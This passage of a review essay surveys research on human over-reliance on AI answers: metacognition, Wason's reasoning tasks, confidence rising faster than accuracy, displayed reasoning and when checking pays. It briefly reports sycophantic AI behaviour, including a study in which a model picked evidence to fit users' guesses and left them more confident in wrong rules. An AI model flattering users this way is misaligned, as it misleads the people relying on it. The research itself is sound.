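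A study of eye doctors offers some evidence that a rival answer produces doubt. In *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), participants made a preliminary decision before they saw the output of an AI system for retinal disease. They became more confident when the AI agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed, even when their own decision was right. When their decision differed from the AI's top prediction, trainees changed it 75.4% of the time and experts 42.6% of the time. Experts may have changed their decisions less often because they held their own answers more strongly, but they may also have trusted the AI less or been right more often.

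### Whether people have correct intuitions about logic

De Neys's explanation works for the bat-and-ball problem only if some people have a fast intuition that points towards five cents. Otherwise, nothing conflicts with their intuition of "10 cents", and they don't doubt it.

Bence Bago and De Neys looked for such intuitions in seven studies published in 2019. They had people answer the bat-and-ball problem under a deadline while a second task occupied their working memory, then let them reconsider for as long as they wanted. Many of the people who ended up with the correct answer had already given it the first time. If slow thinking always had to correct a fast error, most of them should have started with "10 cents".

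The people who get the problem wrong are more relevant to over-reliance. In 2013 De Neys and two colleagues compared the usual problem with an easy version, in which one item's price is given and people only have to subtract. People who gave the tempting wrong answer to the usual problem were less confident in it than in their answer to the easy version. They seem to have had some sense that their answer was questionable, but they gave it anyway. In the model's terms, they had a rival intuition that was too weak to take them past the threshold.

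In 2022, Omid Ghasemi and four colleagues, including Valerie Thompson, questioned whether such intuitions are about logic. Earlier researchers had asked people to judge only whether a conclusion was believable, and found that the argument's validity affected the judgement, suggesting that people noticed it involuntarily. Ghasemi's team added arguments that were structured like valid or invalid ones but whose conclusions could be neither proved nor disproved from the premises. These interfered with people's judgements just as much. People may therefore be responding quickly to an argument's form, which usually but not always goes with its validity. If so, a badly reasoned AI explanation that is laid out like a good argument might trigger the same favourable intuition as a sound one.

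Newman and Thompson (2023) raise a different objection in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*. They argue that De Neys neglected a large literature on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and in particular Ackerman and Thompson's 2017 framework for explaining what starts and stops analytic thought. They also say that theorists abandoned exclusivity long ago. Finally, they regard uncertainty as roughly the inverse of the feeling of rightness, which would make conflict between intuitions a special case of something psychologists already study.

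Part of this dispute is about credit, but it also affects what we should expect from AI users. If only a clash between answers can prompt doubt, a person with a single answer in mind has no reason to doubt it. If doubt depends on how right an answer feels, a single answer can also prompt it by coming slowly or sounding hesitant. The formula above allows for this too, because a weak answer with no rival leaves uncertainty high. The two accounts therefore agree about most cases of AI use, and in both the strength of the AI's answer matters.

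### The feeling of rightness

Ackerman and Thompson (2017) distinguish the feeling of rightness, which comes with the first solution a person thinks of, from final confidence, which is the person's estimate of how likely their final answer is to be correct. The feeling of rightness comes before any reconsideration, so it can influence whether the person reconsiders.

In 2011, Thompson and two colleagues asked people to give the first answer that came to mind, rate how right it felt, and then take as much time as they liked before answering again. People reconsidered less when the first answer had felt right.

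Much of the feeling comes from fluency, which is how easily people read or process something. In experiments that Thompson and colleagues published in 2013, the faster an answer came to mind, the more right it felt. Speed is often a good cue. For example, people recall their own address faster than a former neighbour's, and they are more likely to get it right. But wrong answers can also come to mind quickly, as "10 cents" does.

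AI answers probably make the feeling of difficulty a less useful cue for when to check. When people work something out for themselves, they usually struggle more with harder questions, which gives them a rough idea of when to be careful. An assistant's answer about an obscure point of tax law reads about as easily as its answer about the capital of France, and it arrives about as fast. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) says that instant, fluent answers reduce the signals of difficulty that normally lead people to monitor their thinking, especially when they are novices. This explanation is plausible, but studies showing that people accept fluent answers without checking do not establish it, because they might accept a clumsily written answer too if they trust the tool or want to finish.

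If people are careless when a task feels easy, making it feel harder might make them more careful. A well-known 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and three colleagues seemed to show this. They gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to 40 Princeton students, some of whom read it in a small, faint font. Of the students who read it in a normal font, 90% made at least one mistake, compared with 35% of those who read the faint one. The result, which Kahneman reported in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, suggested that making text harder to read was a simple way to make people think.

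The result did not replicate. In 2015 Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and many colleagues combined the original data with 16 replication attempts, for a total of more than 7,000 people. They found that hard-to-read fonts slowed people down slightly, but they found no effect on how many problems people solved. Thompson's 2013 experiments had produced similar results. Hard-to-read problems took longer, but people did not feel less sure of their answers, and accuracy on the Cognitive Reflection Test improved only among participants of high cognitive ability. Meyer and his colleagues found no benefit even for that group.

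Fluency may still matter, because Alter and his colleagues changed how easily people could read the question, while Thompson's speed results concern how easily an answer comes to mind. A person can struggle to read the bat-and-ball problem and still think of "10 cents" as soon as they have made out the words. Designers of AI tools therefore have little reason to expect that hard-to-read type will make users check answers. Changing the content or tone of the answer is a more promising way to prompt checking.

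### Length, hedging and explanations

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how the length of a language model's explanation affects people's confidence in its answer. They showed people questions with models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

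The researchers also rewrote the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. When confidence was low, the new wording expressed uncertainty, which the default explanations had mostly failed to do. People's estimates moved closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. So people do respond to stated uncertainty, at least when someone asks them to judge each answer.

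In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, and most participants could see answers from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. The improvement seemed to come from fewer people following wrong answers, although some still did. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant.

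In the threshold model, a hedge weakens the AI's answer and so leaves the user more uncertain. But Kim's results are also consistent with the simpler explanation that people take "I'm not sure" as information about the system and rely on it less, as they would with a hesitant colleague. They could do this without any change in how much they deliberate. To tell the two explanations apart, a study would have to measure how much people deliberate as well as how often they agree with the AI.

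More recent evidence shows what an explanation can do when it is wrong. In August 2026 Orson Xu and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own university department, says that explanations written by a language model gave laypeople their largest gain in accuracy when the AI was right, about 13%, and their largest loss when it was wrong, about 21%. If both figures are on the same scale, the gains outweigh the losses only when the AI is right more than

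21 / (13 + 21) = 62%

of the time. Many current systems probably do better than that on common conditions. The users who meet the other cases still have no way of knowing it, because a wrong diagnosis comes with an equally articulate explanation.

The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more than physicians did. Xu suggests that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for a less experienced user the explanation "may become part of the evidence". This is close to what the threshold model predicts, since a physician is more likely to have a strong rival answer. Even physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement, which is one reason some designers build interfaces that ask for the user's answer first.

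### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In most of these studies participants had to choose an answer, but in ordinary life a person who feels uncertain can also admit that they do not know. In film-trivia experiments published in July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they do not know.

The six questions also included what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway* and what colour the turtle is in the animated film *Momo*. The wrong advice came from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers counted "I don't know", a blank or random typing as declining to answer, but a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

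The five experiments differed in a few respects:

- In Study 1a, 314 people either worked alone or could put each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about one request in ten.
- Study 1b, with 310 people, removed that problem by showing wrong answers that the model had produced earlier. All the later experiments used recorded answers too.
- Study 2, with 812 people, added money for half of the participants. They gained $0.10 for a right answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Everyone also rated their confidence after each question.
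- Study 3, with 843 people, dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded participants of the payment rule at every question.
- Study 4, with 853 people, displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| Study | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
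| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In every comparison, the AI reduced "don't know" responses by at least four-fifths, and it made little difference whether people asked for the advice or found it on the screen. In Study 2, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when no money was at stake. The rise was smaller when money was at stake, from about 38 to 74.

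Money helped a little. Marcoccia and her colleagues had predicted that it would make people decline to answer more often, but that AI advice would weaken this effect. Study 3 did not support the second part of the prediction. Money raised the share of declined questions by about nine points without AI and six points with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with money at stake also asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right when AI was available. They could evidently resist some of the wrong advice when they had a reason to, but most of the AI's effect remained.

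The payments also let us work out what misplaced confidence cost. In Study 2, participants who had money at stake and access to the AI got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong. Over six questions they lost, on average,

6 × (0.81 − 0.17) × $0.10 = $0.38.

Those without AI got 33% right and 46% wrong, and lost about eight cents. The people with AI were too confident, but given how sure they felt, their decision to answer was reasonable. Under this payment rule, a person should answer whenever they think they have a better than even chance of being right, and the average confidence among people with AI was 74 out of 100.

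Sensible delegation to a reliable tool may still explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", although Marcoccia and her colleagues rule it out because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it is sensible to follow advice depends on what a person can know about it, and participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Several leading models that the researchers tried in July 2026 failed on Monica's car but were often right about the other films, so a participant used to getting good answers from an assistant had some grounds for expecting one here.

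People in the experiments did not detect the errors. The researchers acknowledge that their results leave open how people behave with an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, replacing "I don't know" with the AI's answer would often be an improvement, because the answer would usually be correct. The harm would come only from the occasional error, which people might be even less likely to notice.

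The AI's confident answers nearly stopped people from declining to answer, as the threshold model predicts for users who have no answer of their own. But they also replaced some correct answers, which Marcoccia and her colleagues find surprising. Conflicting information normally lowers confidence, and people typically move only about a third of the way towards advice. The result is still consistent with the model if we assume that memories of film details are faint.

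In the table of strengths above, a vague memory loses to a confident AI answer without causing any doubt. But nobody measured how strong the memories were, so this explanation describes the result without testing the model.

Differences in procedure may explain part of the contrast with earlier research on advice. Researchers who study advice usually ask people for their own estimate first, so everyone has a rival answer when the advice arrives. In the film experiments, people could read the AI's answer before trying to remember anything. Marcoccia and her colleagues also point out that a web search may turn up sources that contradict each other, while a language model gives one decisive answer. In De Neys's terms, conflicting search results supply the competing answers that a user may lack.

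### Confidence rises more than accuracy

The AI in the film experiments was nearly always wrong, so any increase in confidence was unjustified. Useful AI help should make people more confident, because it makes them more accurate. The concern is that confidence rises more than accuracy does, as it did among Shaw and Nave's participants. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same pattern with AI systems that were not rigged to fail.

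Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test, using ChatGPT at least once on each. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that participants scored about 13 on average, about three points more than an earlier group who worked without AI, but believed they had scored about 17. They were not much more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so their confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

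A second experiment, with 452 people, included a group without AI and offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their own score correctly. The AI users still overestimated their scores. Without AI, the weakest participants overestimated themselves the most, as psychologists usually find, but with AI, strong and weak participants overestimated themselves by similar amounts. In the first experiment, people who knew more about how AI works were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. In the chat logs, most participants pasted in the question and accepted the reply. This probably explains some of the misjudgment, because someone who has not struggled with a problem has little basis for judging how hard it was.

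Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Success and failure of human-AI collaboration in clinical reasoning*, Ong, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave 30 difficult published ophthalmology cases to ten specialists, ten trainee specialists and ten senior medical students. Participants worked with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model they could consult in free conversation. Average accuracy rose from 45% to 60% with the model, but the model alone scored 70%, and one participant in five did worse with its help.

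Participants grew more confident and found the work easier whether the collaboration with the AI succeeded or failed. In 58.6% of the failures, the participant accepted an incorrect idea from the model. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, adds that confidence rose even when a participant abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. Overall, confidence matched accuracy less well with the AI than without it, and in about a third of cases confidence rose without justification.

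The gains also depended on how hard the case was. The AI significantly improved accuracy on cases that more than 47% of participants could solve alone, but not on those that fewer than 30% could solve. People may need some grasp of a case to recognise a good suggestion, which would fit the idea that users need an answer of their own before they can doubt the AI's. It is equally possible that the model was worse at the hardest cases. The study, with 30 participants and 30 cases, is too small to show which explanation is right.

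Smaller clinical studies suggest the same thing, though each is weaker evidence. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney doctors and obstetricians became significantly more confident with an AI tool, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. Junior clinicians' confidence rose from 3.0 to 3.7 on a five-point scale, and senior clinicians' rose from 3.5 to 3.7. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, so the study does not show that their extra confidence was misplaced.

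Another difficulty is that people may become more confident just by looking at a case twice. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed their classification in only 9.7%. No group did the second reading without AI, so some of the increase in confidence may have nothing to do with the AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from images. Their average confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 on a six-point scale when they received advice from an AI system that the researchers had made up, but some of this increase may also have nothing to do with the advice.

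Not every study finds that AI distorts people's view of their own ability. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six problems they would solve on a final test. On average, every group underestimated itself, by 0.93 problems in the group without AI and by 0.53 in the group with AI but no added feedback or rewards. The five groups did not differ significantly in these predictions or in how well people's confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. Predicting a test score is a different task from judging an answer that an assistant has just supplied, and people may view their own skill fairly realistically while trusting the answer on the screen too much.

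## Reasoning that defends an answer instead of testing it

A person who stops to think about an answer may still not test it. They may instead rationalise it, producing reasons for an answer they reached or received in some other way. Peter Wason, a psychologist at University College London, repeatedly observed this in experiments he began around 1960. He and Jonathan Evans first proposed two kinds of thinking to explain it.

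### The four cards

Wason's best-known puzzle, the selection task, dates from 1966. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The participant has to pick only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a card with a vowel on one side and an odd number on the other can break the rule, so the useful cards to turn over are those that could have both.

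| Card | What could be on the back | Could it break the rule? | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An odd number | Yes | Yes |
| D | Any number | No, because the rule is only about vowels | No |
| 4 | A vowel or a consonant | No, because an even number is allowed with either | No |
| 7 | A vowel | Yes | Yes |

The correct choice is A and 7. Brian Gallagher reports in Nautilus that more than 90% of Wason's participants got it wrong, most often by choosing A and 4. One participant was unhappy with the original choice but told Wason, "I would still choose the same ones".

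People who choose A and 4 might be trying to confirm the rule by finding a vowel with an even number, or they might just be choosing the cards that the rule names, a tendency Evans called matching bias. Both explanations predict the same choice under the original rule, but Evans found that adding "not" to the rule could separate them. If the rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it does *not* have an even number on the other", a vowel with an odd number confirms it, so someone seeking confirmation should choose A and 7. Someone who matches should still choose A and 4, and most people do. That choice is now correct, because only a vowel with an even number breaks the rule. Lucas (2007), in a thesis on the selection task, describes the full design, which uses four rules to cover every combination of halves with and without "not".

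People can look for violations when the situation suggests it. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox asked participants to imagine being police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 21, and 75% chose the right cards. Familiarity with drinking laws does not fully explain the improvement. In a 1985 experiment described in Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak used an abstract rule that to take "action A", one must first satisfy "precondition P". Participants solved it 61% of the time, compared with 19% for an arbitrary rule about letters and numbers. Psychologists still disagree about why permission rules are easier. But many people who fail the original task can pick out the cases that would prove a rule wrong and do not think to do so.

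### Reasons that fit whatever was chosen

In 1975 Wason and Evans gave people both kinds of rule, with and without the "not", and asked them to write down their reasons for each card. People's choices mostly followed matching on both rules, but their reasons changed. When matching gave the right cards, people explained that those cards could show the rule to be false, and when it gave the wrong cards, they explained that those cards could show the rule to be true. Even people who had just given the first explanation, which is logically correct, switched to the second when they moved on to the other rule.

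If people had made the correct choices because they understood the logic, that understanding should have carried over from one rule to the next. Wason and Evans concluded that people chose the cards through one process and explained their choices through another, which had no access to what had caused them. It seems unlikely that people reasoned differently about the two rules, perhaps because the word "not" made them think about violations, since two different lines of reasoning would then have to keep leading to the same two cards. Evidence from eye movements also supports Wason and Evans's conclusion. In 2003 Linden Ball, Erica Lucas and two colleagues found that people looked longer at the cards they went on to choose, as one would expect if they mostly thought about cards that had already caught their attention.

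In the 1975 experiment, people justified their own choices. Evans and Wason (1976), in *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task*, studied a situation closer to what happens with an AI answer. They gave separate groups different solutions to the problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they had received, and they were generally very confident in those reasons, even though at most one of the solutions could be right.

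So people can build a case for an answer they didn't come up with or even find tempting. This gives them their own reasons to believe the answer, and those reasons feel like the result of thinking it through. A student who has to explain an AI's solution in a seminar is in a similar position, as is a lawyer who has to defend an AI-drafted argument before a judge.

The experiment differs from ordinary AI use in two ways. The experimenters vouched for the solution, and participants had no reason to suspect them of lying, whereas most AI users know that assistants make mistakes. Participants also had to justify the solution and were never asked whether it was right. The experiment therefore shows how easily people can find reasons for a wrong answer when they try, but not how often they try when the answer comes from an assistant. Most users don't have to explain the answer to anyone, so they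 may not produce reasons at all.

### Tests that cannot expose the error

People who try to test an answer can choose tests that it is bound to pass. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and he told them whether each set followed the rule. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

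One 19-year-old tried 8-10-12, then 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four conformed to Wason's rule, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. The rule was actually any three numbers in increasing order, so every set that fitted her idea also conformed, and testing more of them would never have shown her that she was wrong. A set that broke her rule, such as 1-2-3, would have shown her at once, because Wason would have told her that it conformed.

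Only six of the 29 students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first announcement was wrong, and far more of their sets contradicted an idea they had already written down. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which adapts the task to language models, reports that 21 of the students eventually found the rule.

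Some students held on to a rule after Wason had told them it was wrong. One announced that the middle number was the average of the outer two. After Wason told her this was incorrect, she tried 6-10-14, 7-11-15 and 2-25-48, which all fitted the rejected rule. She then announced that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which is the same rule in different words. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason thought that students like her believed they had found a new rule when they had only reworded the old one.

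Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that seeking cases that fit one's idea is not always a mistake. If a student thinks the rule is "increasing numbers" when it is really "increasing by two", trying 1-5-9 fits the student's idea and still exposes the error. The habit fails when the person's idea is narrower than the truth, and Wason designed his task to create that situation. To be useful, a test must be one that would come out differently if the idea were wrong.

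The same standard applies to testing an AI's claim. Suppose someone building a booking calendar asks an assistant how to recognise a leap year, and it answers that every year divisible by four is one. In fact, years ending in 00 are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The user is careful and checks several years against a printed calendar.

| Year checked | By the AI's rule | In fact | Could this check expose the error? |
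|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Leap year | Leap year | No |
| 2032 | Leap year | Leap year | No |
| 2027 | Ordinary year | Ordinary year | No |
| 2000 | Leap year | Leap year | No |
| 2100 | Leap year | Ordinary year | Yes |

The first four checks feel like diligence, and the user even tried an ordinary year and a century year. But a wrong rule with this flaw would pass all four. If the user was 80% sure beforehand that the rule had no exceptions of this kind, then by Bayes's rule the probability after four passes is

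(0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 80%.

The evidence justifies no extra confidence, though most people would probably feel surer. Asking the assistant why the rule works would not help either. It could truthfully reply that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to go round the Sun, which supports the rule even though the rule is wrong. It would be better to ask whether there are any exceptions, and to test a year for which a likely exception would change the result. Current assistants are unlikely to get leap years wrong, but rules about tax or notice periods have less familiar exceptions of the same kind.

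### When the assistant chooses the evidence

Wason's students had to find their own confirming cases, but an AI assistant can supply them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people do a version of the 2-4-6 task with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule this time was "all three numbers are even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, stated what they thought the rule was and rated how likely they were to be right. The first set was 2-4-6, and the AI supplied the rest, following different instructions in each of five groups.

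| How the AI chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group, whose AI was told to be enthusiastic and agreeable, found the rule 11.8% of the time. The group whose AI had no special instructions matters most for ordinary use. About 94% of its members ended with a wrong rule, and on average they were more confident than when they started. Most people who saw random numbers also failed to find the rule, but their confidence fell sharply, so they at least knew they had not found it. More people dropped out of that group than out of the others, but far too few to explain the difference in how often the groups found the rule.

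Batista and Griffiths argue that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Imagine a participant who guesses "consecutive even numbers" and then sees 8-10-12. If the numbers go up to 100, 48 sets fit that guess, but 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 sets fit the true rule, which is even numbers in any order. If the AI drew at random from all the sets that obey the rule, 8-10-12 would be about 2,600 times as likely (125,000 / 48) under the participant's guess as under the true rule. A rational person who wrongly assumes random drawing should therefore become almost certain of the guess. But an AI that picks numbers to suit the guess would show 8-10-12 under either rule, so the set doesn't help the participant tell the two rules apart.

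This experiment is therefore weaker support for rationalisation than it may seem. Participants could not propose their own numbers, so it does not show whether they would have sought confirmation. They became overconfident without having to defend anything. In daily use the two problems probably combine, because a user who asks "isn't it true that...?" reveals a belief to an agreeable assistant and invites it to agree.

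### People are harder on other people's arguments

There is good evidence that people don't always use reasoning to defend the answer in front of them. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to evaluate their own arguments as if someone else had made them.

In the first experiment, 237 people solved five short logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and with an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their answers. On one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and an answer the participant had not given as the participant's own. Later, 53% of the participants said they had noticed the switch.

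Of those who had not noticed that the argument was their own, 56% rejected it. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for right ones, so they were not just being contrary. Their rejections raised the share with the correct answer from 41% to 62%.

In a second experiment, with 174 people, writing arguments for their answers did participants little good. They gave a quick intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and had a chance to change their answer. Only about 14% did, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. When participants saw the same arguments a few minutes later under another person's name, those who didn't notice the switch rejected 69% of the wrong ones and 43% of the right ones.

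Users may examine an AI's argument less carefully than this evidence suggests, even though the argument is somebody else's. Trouche and colleagues changed two things at once. The argument seemed to come from another person, and it supported a conclusion that the participant now appeared to disagree with. They think the disagreement matters a great deal, since people who agree with a conclusion tend to evaluate the argument for it superficially, whoever made it. A user who asks an assistant a question because they have no answer starts with nothing that the AI's answer could contradict. If that answer then becomes their default, they may read the argument for it as leniently as they would read their own.

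Cameron Jones and his colleagues came closest to testing disagreement with an AI, in an experiment where language models argued with people who had already committed to an answer. Selective scrutiny should have made true claims more persuasive than false ones, but the models were at least as persuasive when they argued for wrong answers. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement is enough to make people catch an AI's errors. However, many of the participants' first answers were close to guesses, and a science question often lacks the information needed to check an argument about it, which a logic problem contains.

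### Why an AI's argument might escape scrutiny

Psychologists use the term epistemic vigilance for the ways people guard against false information from others. One safeguard is to compare a message with what one already believes. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, people favour their own belief when the two conflict, unless they trust the source or find its argument convincing. This safeguard does little for users who have no prior belief to compare.

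Another safeguard is to consider the source. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which people judged logical arguments attributed either to a respected member of a community or to a corrupt politician. They were better at spotting invalid arguments of the same kind when these came from the politician, because suspicion made them reason more carefully. An assistant has no obvious stake in whether a tenant can end a lease early, so the tenant has no such reason to be suspicious of its answer.

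Hugo Mercier, one of Trouche's co-authors, has argued that people are hard to fool in general. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts this for human conversation but not for AI. A person who speaks fluently and confidently risks their reputation if they turn out to be wrong, so listeners can treat these qualities as some evidence of reliability. A language model trained towards what readers prefer can produce the same fluency and confidence without that risk. On this view, people are as vigilant as ever, but the signs they rely on are no longer informative when they come from an AI. The argument is persuasive for one-off answers, but it may be less so for a user who remembers catching the same assistant in several mistakes.

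Knowing that a text comes from an AI might make people more cautious, but the evidence is mixed. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), participants read AI-generated dialogues about health. The roughly 62% who recognised that an AI was involved gave the dialogues an average credibility rating of 4.11, almost the same as the 4.18 from those who thought both speakers were human. This is only a correlation, because participants guessed the source themselves. In experiments summarised in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, labelling a text as written by AI made it less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the effect. In another study in the same review, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further when they thought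 they were talking to a person. People therefore seem to discount arguments somewhat when these are clearly labelled as coming from an AI, but still find them persuasive.

### What displayed reasoning does to the reader

Many assistants now show "reasoning" with their answers, either the text that the model generated before the answer or a summary of it. This text is not always a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the text resembles a person thinking aloud, and so presents the model as something one could defer to. The paper adds that people defer only if they also believe that the model knows more than they do.

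Displayed reasoning could mislead users, but it could also help them, since it might make errors easier to find. Earlier results on explanations were not encouraging. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) directly tested the effect of displayed reasoning. They showed 125 high school graduates problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen so that few could solve them. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material beside the answer.

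| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones than people who saw nothing, as one would want from an explanation. This does not support the paper's conclusion that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The one-sided argument came closer to that pattern, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers by only about four points. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people saw arguments for and against, a drop of about seven points. With roughly 100 judgements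 behind each percentage, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Offering both sides is sensible because it gives readers an objection they might not think of, but this experiment is too small to show that it works.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in reasoning they can see. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgement about a moral situation, shown in a picture and a short text, and said whether the reasoning behind it contained an error. When the researchers had inserted a contradiction, 69% reported an error, and when they had inserted an invented detail, 66% did. When a necessary step was missing, only 39% did. Since 16% also reported errors in reasoning that had none, the true detection rate for omissions is lower than 39%. People judge by the information at hand, as Kahneman argued, so they notice a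 faulty statement more easily than a missing one.

A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 40% compared with a neutral tone. It did not make them agree with the judgement more or trust the system more, so the effect would not have shown up in a questionnaire about trust.

Park and colleagues also found that participants who agreed with the AI's judgement were less likely to report an error. They suggest that people who like a conclusion examine the reasoning less closely, as the belief-bias experiments predict. But noticing an error could just as well have led participants to agree less, and they answered the question about errors first.

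Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*. They asked 50 people to look for errors in GPT-5's reasoning, after altering some of it to contain one mistake. Participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time when the reasoning appeared as plain numbered steps, and 60.0% of the time when the model had given its answer first, without working through the problem. They most liked the format in which the model lays out a plan and then carries it out, but with it they located the error only 57.1% of the time and reported errors in correct reasoning 19.2% of the time, against 7.7% for the plain steps.

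The participants could clearly criticise an AI's reasoning, but they had unusual help. Each saw the same problem in all six formats, some with the error and some without, so a careful reader could find the mistake by comparing them. They also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a user who opens an assistant to get an answer has to decide to look for them.

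## Whether checking is worth the effort

One explanation for why users do not look for errors is that they treat checking like any other task and skip it when the effort seems greater than the benefit. This explanation makes definite predictions and implies that skipping the check is sometimes right.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a user can either accept an assistant's answer or check it first. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* the effort of checking.

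A user who accepts the answer loses *pL* on average. A user who checks pays *c* every time, and still loses *L* when the answer is wrong and the check misses it. Checking is therefore better when

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Take someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula. A wrong formula would cost an hour of repairs, and a two-minute check would catch 70% of errors. If the assistant is wrong one time in five, a check saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 60 = 8.4 minutes on average, well above its cost. If the assistant is wrong one time in fifty, a check saves only 0.84 minutes, so the user does better to skip it. The break-even point is

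*p* = 2 / (0.7 × 60) = 4.8%.

Changing one number at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Situation | *d* | *L* (minutes) | *c* (minutes) | Check if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet formula | 0.7 | 60 | 2 | 4.8% |
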